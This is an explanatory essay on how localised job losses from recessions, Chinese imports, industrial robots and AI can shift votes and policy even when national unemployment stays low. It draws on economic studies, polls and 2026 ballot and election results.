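Survey answers have no direct consequences for the people giving them, so votes on real laws are a useful check. Californians vote directly on proposed laws, called ballot propositions, and the results show what voters in each area wanted on a specific issue, whichever party they support.

Brunner, Ross and Washington (2011), in *Economics and Policy Preferences*, compared these results with changes in local demand for labour between 1990 and 2004. Researchers usually construct an instrument for local demand by combining an area's mix of industries with how those industries are doing elsewhere. If aircraft makers are cutting jobs across the country, demand for labour will fall in a town with many aircraft workers, whatever its voters think.

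Brunner and colleagues found that support for redistributive measures fell when the local job market improved. If the effect is symmetrical, support rises where jobs disappear, which would agree with the panel studies. Votes on measures with little connection to the economy shifted in the same political direction, but less. Brunner and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people like their opinions to be consistent, so a change of mind about taxes can spread to other issues.

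Like the county studies of layoffs, this comparison cannot detect a shift that all areas share, so the Californian result is consistent with the fall in American support for welfare after 2008.

### Growing up in a recession

Recessions have a more lasting effect on the young. In *Growing up in a Recession*, Giuliano and Spilimbergo (2014) used American surveys from 1972 to 2010 to compare people who had grown up in different regions and years. Those who had lived through a regional recession when young were more likely to believe that success depends on luck rather than effort. They also wanted more redistribution and tended to vote for left-wing parties. The effect was long-lasting, and it was strongest for recessions experienced between the ages of 18 and 25.

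This looks like what Martén calls learning. Giuliano and Spilimbergo measured the state of the economy around each person, whether or not that person had lost a job, so everyone who comes of age in a bad regional job market might learn the same lesson. That could be many more people than become unemployed.

Bietenbeck and Thiemann (2023), in *Revisiting the effect of growing up in a recession on attitudes*, reran the analysis and confirmed the main result, an effect on answers to direct questions about redistribution. They also found this effect in newer surveys and in a separate international survey, but the results for other outcomes were less clear.

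Hansen and Stutzer (2021), in *Experiencing Booms and Busts in the Welfare State and Support for Redistribution*, found that Europeans who had lived through both high unemployment and low unemployment benefits between the ages of 18 and 25 were more left-wing and wanted more redistribution later in life. This suggests a recession's lasting effect on political views depends partly on how the state treats the unemployed at the time.

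All three studies concern recessions or high unemployment. A rise in unemployment of one or two points without a recession would presumably have a smaller effect, unless a hiring freeze concentrated the rise among people of this age.

### From private opinions to policy

A change of opinion can become law only if the issue matters enough to people to affect what they do. Many people who say in surveys that they want higher benefits vote on other issues. Martén gives this as one reason why job loss did not change how Swedes voted, since they also cared about health care and schools.

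Somebody must then turn a general wish into a specific demand. Parties do this when they compete over economic policy. In Europe, income predicts people's views on redistribution better in countries where the parties disagree sharply about it than in countries where the parties agree. Where the main parties offer similar economic policies, unions or protest movements may take up the demand, or voters may turn to a radical party.

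Finally, politicians have to be willing to act. The political scientist John Kingdon described how a "policy window" opens for a short time when people have noticed a problem, a worked-out proposal is available and the political mood is favourable. A crisis can open one, but the law that passes is often a proposal that somebody prepared years before.

### Relief in the 1930s

The United States went through all of these steps during the Great Depression. Unemployment rose from about 3% in 1929 to about 25% in 1933. The Unemployed Councils protested, cities ran short of money for relief, and in November 1932 voters replaced President Herbert Hoover with Franklin Roosevelt. In May 1933 Congress provided $500 million for relief, and the following winter a federal programme put about four million people to work within a few months.

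Pressure continued after relief had begun. Large strikes broke out in 1934. Francis Townsend, a retired doctor in California, built a mass movement around a proposed pension of $200 a month for everyone over 60, and Senator Huey Long of Louisiana wanted to cap private fortunes and share out the excess. In 1935 Congress funded a much bigger jobs programme and passed the Social Security Act, which created federal old-age pensions and a national system of unemployment insurance. The law offered far less than the movements had demanded. For elderly people in need, for instance, the federal government would pay half of a state pension, contributing up to $15 a month.

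Relief came after the protests, but that does not prove the protests caused it, and historians and social scientists disagree about how much they mattered. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued in the 1970s that governments expand relief when the poor cause disorder and cut it back when order returns. Others, such as Theda Skocpol, give more weight to government institutions, elections and officials. Several people who drafted the Social Security Act had worked on unemployment insurance in Wisconsin, which passed its own law in 1932, so they had a proposal ready when national legislation became politically possible.

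Unemployment rose by about 22 points from 1929 to 1933, eleven times as much as in a two-point rise. In today's labour force, a rise that large would put more than 37 million additional people out of work. Unemployment had also been very high for years before Congress passed the Social Security Act.

Even in October 1935, with about a fifth of the workforce still unemployed, most Americans did not want more government spending on relief and recovery. In a Gallup poll that month, about 60% thought this spending was too high and only 9% thought it was too low. The organised groups that wanted more were a minority, but the president had large majorities in Congress and an election to win the next year.

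## Can job losses shift politics without moving the national unemployment rate?

Job losses can shift politics without moving the national unemployment rate if they fall on a few places or occupations. Competition from Chinese imports eliminated roughly 1 to 2.5 million US jobs in the 2000s, too few in any one year to stand out in the national rate. The places that lost those jobs still moved about one point towards Republican presidential candidates relative to the rest of the country. Studies of industrial robots report similar shifts. However, many of these estimates are only marginally statistically significant, and people who lose work to machines often blame something else.

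### How many jobs Chinese imports cost

China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and its share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010. Economists call the effect on American industry the China shock. Estimates of the jobs lost differ because they cover different years and because some include indirect losses, such as those at a closed factory's suppliers.

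According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson first estimated the loss at 982,000 manufacturing jobs. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *China trade shock* (2025) gives 1.5 to 2 million for the same years. A widely quoted figure of 2.4 million covers a longer period, but Autor has called two million "something of an upper bound". The Cato Institute puts the central estimate at 1.2 million. The table compares these figures with the American labour force of about 143 million in 2000.

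| Jobs lost | Years | Share of the labour force | Share lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 982,000 | 2000–2007 | 0.7% | 0.10% |
| 1.2 million | 1999–2011 | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| 1.5–2 million | 2000–2007 | 1.0–1.4% | 0.15–0.20% |
| 2.4 million | 1999–2011 | 1.7% | 0.14% |

National unemployment was 4.0% in 2000 and 4.6% in 2007, after the years in which Chinese imports grew fastest.

The losses were concentrated in places that made furniture, clothing, toys and other goods that China began to export cheaply. If, for illustration, half of the 2.4 million lost jobs had been in places with a tenth of the labour force, those places would have lost more than 8% of their jobs and the rest of the country less than 1%. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2016), in *The China Shock*, found that wages and labour-force participation in the affected areas stayed low, and unemployment stayed high, for at least a decade.

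Government support replaced little of the lost income. The researchers compared an area more exposed to Chinese imports than 75% of areas with one more exposed than only 25%. Annual income fell by $549 more per adult in the more exposed area, while federal assistance rose by only $58 per person, according to MIT News.

Critics dispute the size of these effects. The Cato Institute points out that American manufacturers added 600,000 jobs after 2011 while imports from China rose by 21%, and suspects that the recession explains some of the earlier losses. AEI, a conservative think tank, cites Jonathan Rothwell's finding that the effect for 2000–2007 was 21% smaller when he analysed those years separately from the 1990s. But it also cites a study by Jakubik and Stolzenburg that found an effect a third larger than the original estimate. The national totals are the least certain estimates because,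 like the county studies of layoffs, they rest mainly on comparisons between places. There is stronger evidence that some places lost far more jobs than others.

### How the exposed places voted

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, studied how these places voted. They measured the exposure of each local labour market by its mix of industries:

$$E_j = \sum_k s_{jk}\, g_k$$

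Here $s_{jk}$ is the share of workers in place $j$ who worked in industry $k$ in 2000, and $g_k$ is the growth in Chinese imports of that industry's products, as a percentage of everything Americans had bought from the industry at the start. If a tenth of a town's workers made furniture, Chinese furniture imports grew by 20 points, and no other local industry faced Chinese competition, the town's exposure would be 2 points. The average exposure was 0.71 points.

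American demand can distort this measure. If Americans buy more furniture, imports may rise while local factories also hire, which would hide the harm from competition. The researchers therefore used the growth in Chinese exports of the same goods to eight other rich countries, such as Germany and Japan, as an instrument. Growth across all of these countries probably came from Chinese factories becoming more competitive.

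The table compares places at the 75th and 25th percentiles of exposure. Each figure is the difference between their changes over the period, in percentage points.

| Outcome | Years | Extra change in the more exposed place |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout of registered voters, House elections | 2002–2010 | +2.6 |
| Fox News's share of the cable news audience | 2004–2012 | +5.2 |
| Chance that a Republican wins the House seat | 2002–2010 | +11.8 |
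| Chance that a conservative Republican wins it | 2002–2016 | +13.2 (marginally significant) |
| Republican share of the House vote | 2002–2010 | −0.5 (could be chance) |
| Republican share of the presidential vote | 2000–2008 | +0.9 (marginally significant) |
| Republican share of the presidential vote | 2000–2016 | +1.0 (marginally significant) |

Republicans could win more House seats without winning more votes because they seem to have gained support in competitive districts and lost it in districts that one party always won. The estimates for each type of district are imprecise. The estimated effect on seats is barely statistically significant, so the true effect could be far smaller than 12 points.

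Moderate Democrats were the main losers. Conservative Republicans gained in counties where most people were non-Hispanic white, and liberal Democrats gained in the others. In more exposed districts, donors on the left gave about 35% more to congressional candidates and donors on the right about 23% more, while moderate donors' giving showed no clear change. Autor and colleagues warn that splitting the data by race increases the risk of false positives, and they call their evidence for a political realignment strong but not definitive.

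Exposed House districts were no more likely to elect Republicans in 2004, 2006 or 2008. The Republican gain first appeared in 2010, when national unemployment was close to 10% and the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, was at its height. So the House result is not a clean example of politics shifting while national unemployment is steady. Job losses from imports may have taken years to affect votes, or they may have affected them only after a deep recession made voters angrier. But exposed places were still more likely to elect Republicans in 2016, when unemployment was under 5%, and the shift in the presidential vote was no smaller than in 2008.

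Che and colleagues, studying the same imports, found instead that Democrats gained votes in exposed counties in House elections. Their one estimate for presidential elections suggested that Republicans lost votes. Autor and colleagues reply that the presidential estimate covers an earlier period, 1992 to 2008, and mixes elections with and without an incumbent president running. Their own House estimate is also slightly negative for Republican votes, so the two studies agree more about House votes than about presidential ones.

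### Why trade might help the right when layoffs help the left

The gain for Republicans is surprising, since higher county unemployment and mass layoffs both tend to widen the Democratic lead. Economists have suggested that job losses from foreign competition can have a different effect. In one theory, which Autor and colleagues discuss, people can identify with their economic class or with their nation and culture. A trade shock makes national and cultural identity more important, so the people it hurts ask for protection from foreigners and care less about redistribution.

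That fits the pattern of votes, but Autor and colleagues cannot rule out a simpler explanation. When a town loses tax revenue and more residents claim benefits, groups compete for less money, and each may turn to the party it sees as its defender.

Local job losses can also change policy without changing who holds office. Feigenbaum and Hall found that members of Congress from districts exposed to Chinese imports voted in a more protectionist direction on trade bills. This shift was the same size in safe Democratic and safe Republican districts, and about twice as large in competitive ones. Representatives who fear losing the next election may respond to angry voters before the election takes place.

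### Do trade losses hurt the government?

Jensen, Quinn and Weymouth (2016), in *Winners and Losers in International Trade*, asked whether voters punish the president's party for trade. They counted jobs in 3,105 counties for the six presidential elections from 1992 to 2012, and grouped the jobs by wage and by whether foreign firms could compete for the work. They treated work as open to foreign competition if its industry was clustered in a few places, as film studios are, because such industries can sell to distant customers. Grocery shops are spread across the country because they must be near their customers.

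The county comparison held the local unemployment rate and the size of its fluctuations constant. The table shows how the incumbent party's vote share changed when a county had one standard deviation more of each kind of job.

| Kind of job open to foreign competition | Change in the incumbent party's share |
|---|---|
| Low-wage manufacturing, such as carpet and yarn mills | −1.3 points |
| High-wage manufacturing, such as car plants | +0.5 |
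| High-wage services, such as software and investment banking | +1.3 |
| Low-wage services, such as theme parks | +1.5 |

The loss from low-wage manufacturing was about twice as large in swing states and about a third smaller in other states. A president therefore has more reason to protect these jobs than one would expect from their number.

Jensen and colleagues argue that trade affects workers before it affects the unemployment rate. A factory that loses orders to a foreign rival may first cut overtime, then hours, then wages, and only later jobs. Until it cuts jobs, its workers feel less secure but all still count as employed.

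The researchers also compared sixteen national elections from 1952 to 2012. When the trade balance worsened by 1% of national output in the year before an election, the governing party lost about four points. This estimate deserves less weight than the county results because it is large and based on very few elections. The county results have a weakness too. They use no instrumental variable, and places with many yarn mills may differ from other places in ways that affect votes but have nothing to do with trade.

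The American studies agree that job losses from trade moved votes but disagree about who gained. Autor and colleagues found that Republicans gained ground in places exposed to trade while George W. Bush was president, which is not what we would expect if voters simply punished the government.

### Western Europe

Stanig and Colantone (2018), in *The Trade Origins of Economic Nationalism*, studied the same surge in Chinese imports in 15 West European countries between 1988 and 2007. They measured each region's exposure from its historical mix of industries and used Chinese imports to the United States as their instrument. Nationalist and radical right parties did better in more exposed regions. The elections they studied all took place before the financial crisis could affect them, so the European result is a better test than the American one of whether localised losses matter without a deep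 national recession.

In *Globalisation and economic nationalism*, Colantone and Stanig report that people in regions exposed to Chinese competition voted in much the same way whether or not they worked in a competing industry. Hays, Lim and Spoon point to the same pattern in earlier research, where people hurt by globalisation were no more likely than others to want a closed economy, yet exposed regions moved towards the radical right. They argue that a local shock first changes people's beliefs and attitudes, which then change their votes.

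There is evidence that most people who change their vote in a downturn have kept their jobs. When a large factory closes, its former workers are a small part of the electorate, but shops lose customers, house prices fall and the council has less to spend. Local teachers and shopkeepers see these effects. The national unemployment rate may barely change, because it averages the area with places that lost no jobs.

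### Robots

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, found that Donald Trump had significantly more support in 2016 in American labour markets more exposed to industrial robots, which do jobs such as welding and packing with little human control. This held after they accounted for offshoring and imports. They estimated that if exposure to robots had not increased in the years just before the election, Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton and made her president.

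Autor and colleagues similarly estimate that Clinton would have won the same three states if Chinese imports had grown half as much. Both claims can be true because Trump won each state by less than one point, and by about 78,000 votes in total. Switching four voters in a thousand from Trump to Clinton would have reversed all three results. In an election that close, many influences were large enough to be decisive, so the calculations reflect the closeness of the race more than the power of robots or trade. They also assume that the parties would have chosen the same candidates and fought the same campaign.

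Measuring one person's exposure to robots is harder than measuring a region's, because automation changes the jobs people have. A former welder who now drives a delivery van looks safe from factory robots if researchers consider only his present job. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, dealt with this by estimating which job he would probably have had before automation. In simplified form, the exposure of person $i$ is

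$$R_i = r_{ct} \sum_j p_{ij}\, a_j$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the chance that someone like person $i$ would have worked in occupation $j$ in the older labour market, $a_j$ is how easily machines can do that occupation's work, and $r_{ct}$ is how fast the person's country was installing robots that year. The van driver still has a high score if men of his age, schooling and region used to become welders.

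People with higher scores were more likely to support radical right parties, even after Anelli and colleagues accounted for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional values and exposure to globalisation. An earlier version of the research, which covered 14 countries from 1993 to 2016, also found that more exposed people were less satisfied with their government and with democracy, and less confident that they could influence politics.

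The score depends on age, education and place, which also affect votes for other reasons. A low-skilled man from an old industrial region would score highly even if no robot had ever affected him, and he might lean towards the radical right anyway. The pace of robot adoption helps to separate the effect of robots from these other influences, since the score should matter more where and when firms install more robots. The finding is also slightly at odds with the lack of a clear rise in authoritarian views among British workers in routine jobs, although people can vote for a radical party without holding such views.

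Colantone told Bocconi University that people who lose from automation and people who lose from globalisation vote in similar ways. But he said that imports from low-wage countries ruined whole industrial districts, while firms that buy robots are usually successful, so their regions at least have money that the state could redistribute.

### People who gain from technology vote too

New technology also raises many workers' pay, and these workers may outnumber those it hurts. In *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, Gallego, Kurer and Schöll followed British workers from 1997 to 2017 and compared their politics with how much computing and communications technology their industries had installed. As digital technology spread in their industries, workers with middle and high levels of education benefited economically. They also became more likely to vote, to support the Conservatives, and to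 support whichever party was in government.

Technology can push one group towards the radical right and another towards the governing party at the same time. Suppose it leaves 10% of voters worse off, and the governing party loses ten points of support among them. If another 50% of voters gain, and the party's support among them rises by two points, the two changes cancel out. The party's national vote share would stay the same, but the country would be more divided.

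Autor and colleagues note that new technology has affected both factory towns and wealthy cities full of office workers, while Chinese competition mostly affected factory towns. They suggest that this concentration made trade a more powerful political issue. If they are right, a technology that displaces as many workers as Chinese competition did, but in every city, may produce a weaker reaction.

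### Whom do people blame?

In national election surveys, Americans whose jobs are easier to automate are more likely to oppose free trade agreements and immigration, even after allowing for the usual explanations of these attitudes. One reason they oppose these rather than automation is that Americans view technology favourably, although they worry that it will take jobs, as Wu (2023) notes from a decade of surveys in *Restrict foreigners, not robots*. Wu concludes from a survey experiment that they respond to the threat of automation by supporting restrictions on outsiders, which they believe will help wages and employment at home.

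Telling people that automation is taking their jobs may not change their political views. In three experiments by the political scientist Baobao Zhang, people who learned more about automation were no less opposed to globalisation, and no more supportive of policies to prepare workers for new technology, according to a summary by the Berkman Klein Center (2019). Those who had blamed immigration and trade kept their views even when the evidence showed that automation was the greater risk to jobs, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019).

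Other experiments have found larger effects. Naked Capitalism's *Workers’ Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023) describes one in which workers who became more afraid of automation wanted higher taxes and more redistribution, and planned to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation. In another American survey experiment, people who had already lost a job to robots or foreign competition were more likely to favour nationalist policies, but the difference disappeared among those who were told the cause of the losses.

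The results may differ because the experiments changed different things and used different questions. General information about automation can leave people thinking that it will happen to somebody else, while a threat to their own jobs is harder to ignore. People can also support redistribution without changing their minds about who is to blame for job losses, because it helps them whatever the cause. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) makes a related distinction between policies that compensate workers and policies that try to prevent technological change.

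Misplaced blame for job losses affects which parties gain votes. If workers displaced by robots think that imports or immigrants took their jobs, they will support parties that promise tariffs and border controls. This may help to explain why exposure to robots is associated with voting for the radical right. Robots can therefore change an election even if no one campaigns against them. Parties can also influence whom people blame by giving them a convincing explanation for their losses.

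### Why the national rate can miss slow losses

The unemployment rate depends on how fast people lose jobs, not on how many have lost one over the years. If $J$ people lose their jobs each year, stay unemployed for $w$ weeks on average, and the labour force is $L$, the unemployment rate is higher by

$$\Delta u = \frac{J}{L} \times \frac{w}{52}$$

The highest estimate of the China shock, 2.4 million jobs over twelve years, is 200,000 a year. In a labour force of 143 million, the effect on the rate would be:

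| Average time out of work | Rise in the national unemployment rate |
|---|---|
| 24 weeks | 0.06 points |
| 1 year | 0.14 points |
| 2 years | 0.28 points |

The rate stops rising at this level even though the losses continue, because each year's newly unemployed replace people who have left unemployment. After twelve years, 2.4 million people have lost a job. That is about three-quarters of the number who would become unemployed within a year if the rate suddenly rose by one point and people stayed out of work for 24 weeks. The sudden rise would look like a serious warning in the national statistics, but the slow loss would barely be visible in them.

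Even these small figures may be too high, because labour-force participation fell in the places that lost jobs to China. Hiring elsewhere can also offset the losses in the national total, although Autor, Dorn and Hanson had found no such gains in other industries by 2016.

The effect of job losses on votes can build up over time even if the unemployment rate does not. Someone who takes a worse-paid job after a factory closes is no longer counted as unemployed, but her pay, her town and her view of politics may not recover for years. The surge in Chinese imports had been over for most of a decade by the 2016 election, yet the counties exposed to it were still voting more Republican than they had in 2000.

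## Has AI already changed politics while unemployment is low?

Americans became more hostile to AI during a year when unemployment fell, and some of that hostility has led to restrictions. In November 2026, voters opposed development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. But these campaigns were mainly about electricity, water and the cost of living. It is much less clear whether fear of losing work to AI has changed how people vote.

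### Low unemployment and little hiring

American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, about half a point lower than a year earlier. Bloomberg's *US Payrolls Rise After October Drop, Unemployment Marches Higher* (2025) reported a rate of 4.6% for November 2025, which was later revised to 4.5%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a rate of 4.4% for December 2025 and rates between 4.1% and 4.3% from March to October 2026.

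Most of the fall in the unemployment rate seems to come from a smaller labour force, which shrank by about 1 million over the year, according to Rainey. That implies a labour force of about 171.5 million people a year earlier, of whom 4.5%, or 7.7 million, were unemployed. By November 2026, about 800,000 fewer people were unemployed, but about 200,000 fewer had jobs. If the missing million had all stayed in the labour force without finding work, the rate would now be 4.6%. This estimate is rough because the Bureau updates its population figures every January. Some of the million will have retired or left the country, so they are not all hidden unemployment.

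Economists disagree about the November figures. Employers cut 6,000 jobs, when forecasters had expected them to add about 90,000. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics still called the report "awesomely strong", because he thinks nearly everyone who wants a job has one. But hourly wages rose by 3.0% over the year and prices by 3.7%, so the average worker could buy less than a year earlier. Any attempt to explain the year's politics by AI has to take this into account, because inflation has recently hurt governments more than unemployment has.

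There is little sign of mass unemployment among graduates. In October, 2.6% of people aged 25 and over with a bachelor's degree were unemployed, compared with 3.4% of everyone in that age group. Professional and business services, which include much office work, had added 269,000 jobs since a low point a year earlier. These figures don't show how graduates under 25 are faring, and a hiring freeze hurts them first.

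### How many jobs has AI cost?

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They counted only cuts that a company announced and blamed on AI, so the total leaves out people whom companies never hired and teams that shrank because nobody replaced the people who left. It may also include jobs that AI did not take. In *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026), Kate Fortmueller, who studies film and television labour at Georgia State University, says that executives often seem to use AI as an excuse for cuts they want to make for shareholders.

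Even taken at face value, 208,000 layoffs over three and a half years, or about 59,000 a year, are too few to show up in the unemployment rate. If each person is out of work for 24 weeks, about 27,000 are unemployed at any one time, which is less than 0.02% of the labour force.

The layoffs did not build up steadily either. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 121,401 job cuts that employers blamed on AI from January to October 2026, about a fifth of all announced cuts. Nearly a third of the AI cuts, 38,579, came in May, when they made up about 40% of all announced cuts. In October, the month before Americans voted, employers blamed AI for only 1,265 cuts, the fewest of the year.

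AI has also created jobs, mostly in construction. Goldman estimates that employment in the kinds of construction that data centres depend on is 319,000 above its normal trend. This is an estimate of extra work, not a count of people, and the work ends when the buildings are finished. The figure should not simply be subtracted from the number of layoffs, especially since a laid-off copywriter in New York is unlikely to become an electrician in Louisiana.

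The largest estimates concern people employers never hired. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a non-profit that helps workers adapt to AI. The report found that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

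| Estimate | Jobs | Share of today's labour force |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs attributed to AI, May 2023 to October 2026 | 208,000 | 0.12% |
| Goldman's estimate of AI's net drag (11,000 jobs a month), over a year | 132,000 | 0.08% |
| White-collar jobs missing, compared with the 2005–19 trend | 1.5 million | 0.9% |
| White-collar jobs missing, compared with the 2015–19 trend | 3 million | 1.8% |

The last row comes from Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs*, which uses a shorter period of faster growth, 1.9% a year, as its baseline. Starting from 30 million jobs, raising the baseline growth rate by half a percentage point a year adds about a million missing jobs after seven years. Levanon's figures also imply a larger white-collar workforce than the Burning Glass report's, so the two don't cover quite the same jobs.

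Neither figure is a count of unemployed people. If all 1.5 million people missing from white-collar work were unemployed, the unemployment rate would be about 4.9%, nearly a percentage point higher than it is. Many of them must be in other jobs or outside the labour force.

### Why the cause is disputed

The Burning Glass report says that AI may not explain the whole gap. Interest rates rose, which makes firms more careful about hiring, and many firms had hired too many people during the pandemic. The timing also suggests other causes, because white-collar employment began to fall in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few firms could have reorganised their work around it. Even now, only 25% of American workplaces use AI, according to the Census Bureau.

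AI could also eliminate jobs without doing any of the work. Andy Challenger, whose firm counts layoffs, said in April that whether or not AI replaces particular jobs, the money for those jobs is going to AI. A company that cuts staff to pay for computers might truthfully attribute the layoffs to AI, but fewer people would then have to do the same work or leave it undone.

Economists who looked for a broad effect of AI on jobs found none at first. The Budget Lab at Yale compared the mix of occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT. According to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse—for now*, the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had hardly changed after 33 months, and the unemployed were no more likely than before to come from exposed jobs. The researchers said their method would detect a large disruption but miss a small one. In Denmark,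 Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys to official records and found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours in their first two years.

Those results are now more than a year old, and newer evidence points to a narrow effect. Goldman found a statistically significant link between an industry's use of AI and both weaker job growth and higher unemployment. In August 2026 its economists thought the effects were limited to a few industries and workers. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that by late October a Goldman memo described the effects as spreading to finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

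Young people in exposed jobs seem to have been hit hardest. A study by Stanford's Digital Economy Lab found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been (reported in Faisal, 2026, *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*). The Burning Glass figures are milder, with the entry-level share of job advertisements 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use a lot of AI and barely changed in the economy as a whole.

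AI appears to have reduced hiring for some young office workers, but its share of the 1.5 million missing jobs is unknown. Goldman expects slow hiring and few layoffs to continue through 2027, and AI to displace more people after that. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes this as a delay. Goldman's economists also warn that the damage may appear only in a recession, because employers have tended to cut routine jobs in recessions and not bring them back. If that happens, voters would see AI job losses and an ordinary recession at the same time, and it would be very hard to tell which they were reacting to.

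### The votes against data centres

The clearest political change of 2026 was in local votes. J.P. Morgan Asset Management counted 41 ballot measures involving data centres that November, and voters opposed development in 40 of them. Stephanie Aliaga, a strategist at the firm, described the results as a defeat for the AI build-out.

These votes fit the definition of a backlash, because hostility had turned into concrete restrictions. But 40 out of 41 doesn't measure national opinion, since these proposals get on the ballot where people already care about the subject, often because opponents of a project have organised. Places that welcomed a data centre, or never thought about one, mostly held no such vote. Aliaga also noted that attempts to slow construction before the election had been temporary or had struggled to make progress.

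Jobs were probably not the main reason for these results. Cameron reports that people worried about data centres' use of electricity and water, and came to see the buildings as a symbol of the cost of living in general. Electricity prices had been rising, partly because of demand from data centres. In Texas, where local activists had protested against new sites, the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico called for stricter environmental rules for data centres.

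A local voter who cared only about jobs had a reason to vote for a data centre, because building one brings construction work to the area. Refusing it protects nobody's office job, because the same AI will run on computers in another county. Some voters may still have used the measure to express a general dislike of AI, including what it might do to their work. The vote totals can't show how many did. To find out, researchers would need to ask voters for their reasons, or compare support for the measures among people in jobs more and less exposed to AI.

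### AI in the midterm campaigns

Candidates talked about AI in the midterms, but they mixed several complaints together. *AI is primarily a blue state problem* (Bove, 2026) describes Democrats who criticised the Trump administration's approach to AI, and some who wanted a moratorium on new data centres. Senator Bernie Sanders supported such a moratorium. Mallory McMorrow, a Democrat running in Michigan, published a plan that covered online safety and taxes on the wealth that AI creates. Only the tax proposal has much to do with jobs.

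The polls of 2026 have the same problem.

| Poll | What people said |
|---|---|
| University of Pennsylvania, May | 65% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans and 73% of independents |
| NBC News, March | 20% thought Republicans would handle AI better and 19% thought Democrats would |
| TIAA, a pension provider, October | 40% saw AI at work as a threat to their retirement plans, and 51% of Gen Z did |

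People may want more regulation because of fake videos, children's use of chatbots or fear of losing their jobs, and the Pennsylvania figures don't distinguish between these reasons. The TIAA question comes closest to measuring economic fear, but it is about retirement, not voting.

The most useful result for predicting elections is NBC's finding that about six in ten people did not think either party would handle AI better. Democrats usually have an advantage on unemployment, which is one reason they tend to do better in counties where it is higher. So if AI puts people out of work, the political effect may depend on whether voters see the problem as unemployment, which would help Democrats, or as AI, which currently helps neither party. Rebecca Lissner, a former adviser in the Biden administration, wrote in February that either party could make use of the discontent.

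Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress going into the midterms, and Democrats won both houses. This is weak evidence of a vote against AI, because governing parties usually lose ground in midterms, and an unpopular president and prices rising faster than pay would have cost Republicans votes in any year.

Polls also cannot show whether worry about AI causes people to change their vote, because anxious people may already differ from others in age, work and politics. The experiments on automation avoid this problem, and suggest that fear for one's own job changes opinions more than general information does. If AI works the same way, national warnings about white-collar work would change people's opinions less than cuts in their own occupations.

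### Where the exposed workers live

Earlier waves of automation mostly threatened factory and other routine work, and many of the places most exposed to them voted Republican. Brookings found that the most exposed congressional districts included rural and industrial parts of Alabama, Georgia, Indiana, Ohio and Wisconsin. AI reverses this pattern. Brookings' *The political geography of AI exposure* (2026) reports that 62 of the 100 most exposed counties voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election, although Republicans carry the great majority of American counties. Those 62 hold 75% of the top 100's population.

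The researchers, Mark Muro, Todd Jones and Shriya Methkupally, attribute this to the kinds of work people do in different places, not to their politics. Offices are concentrated in big cities, which vote Democratic. In Manhattan, between 14% and 19% of workers are in occupations where AI is already doing some of the work, compared with between 13% and 17% in Massachusetts, New York, California and Washington, D.C.

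The measure relies on records of how people use Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic. A task that Claude does outright counts twice as much as one that a person and Claude do together. This weighting makes the measure closer to one of displacement risk than older measures, which often counted any task that AI might speed up. In discussing an earlier version of this research, Brookings itself had cautioned that exposure includes workers whom AI helps.

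In the Claude usage data that the Yale researchers examined, programming dominated and writing was also overrepresented. There was little correlation between where AI could be useful and where people were using Claude. A measure based on this data will probably overstate the exposure of places with many programmers, such as Seattle and the San Francisco Bay Area, and understate that of places where people do office work with other tools. Both kinds of place tend to vote Democratic, so the general pattern may well hold, but the ranking of counties is less certain.

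Some people have connected this map to election results. In June 2026, candidates endorsed by Zohran Mamdani, the democratic socialist mayor of New York City, defeated several Democratic incumbents in primary elections. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Brookings paper just accidentally explained Zohran Mamdani*, argued that white-collar workers' fear of AI helps explain these wins. The wins are an example of radical candidates advancing inside a mainstream party while unemployment was about 4.2%. But the Brookings researchers did not study the primaries or claim that exposure affects how people vote.

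I don't find the argument convincing as it stands. Manhattan is exposed to AI, but it also has very high rents, a young and educated population and a long left-wing tradition, any of which could explain the votes. A fair test would compare neighbourhoods with similar rents, ages and past votes but different exposure to AI, and check whether the more exposed ones moved further towards Mamdani's candidates after AI arrived. Even then, the result would only describe Democratic primary voters, a small part of the electorate.

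The location of exposed workers matters more if many of them start losing their jobs to AI. Suppose 15% of a county's workers are in exposed occupations and employers cut a tenth of those jobs. The county would lose 1.5% of its jobs, somewhat more than in the median mass layoff in the Cleveland Fed paper. Those layoffs widened the Democratic lead by about half a point. A shift of that size in either direction would not change which party wins Manhattan.

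AI might affect politics in Arizona and Georgia, which Trump won in 2024 and which are among the fifteen most exposed states. Companies have also been building data centres there, so voters could complain about both jobs and electricity. Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts University calls the exposed suburbs the "Wired Belt". He told Fortune (2026) that their voters lean Democratic but moved to the right in 2024, and he thinks swings of about 100,000 votes are possible in swing states. Trump's combined lead in the three states that decided the 2016 election was smaller than that.

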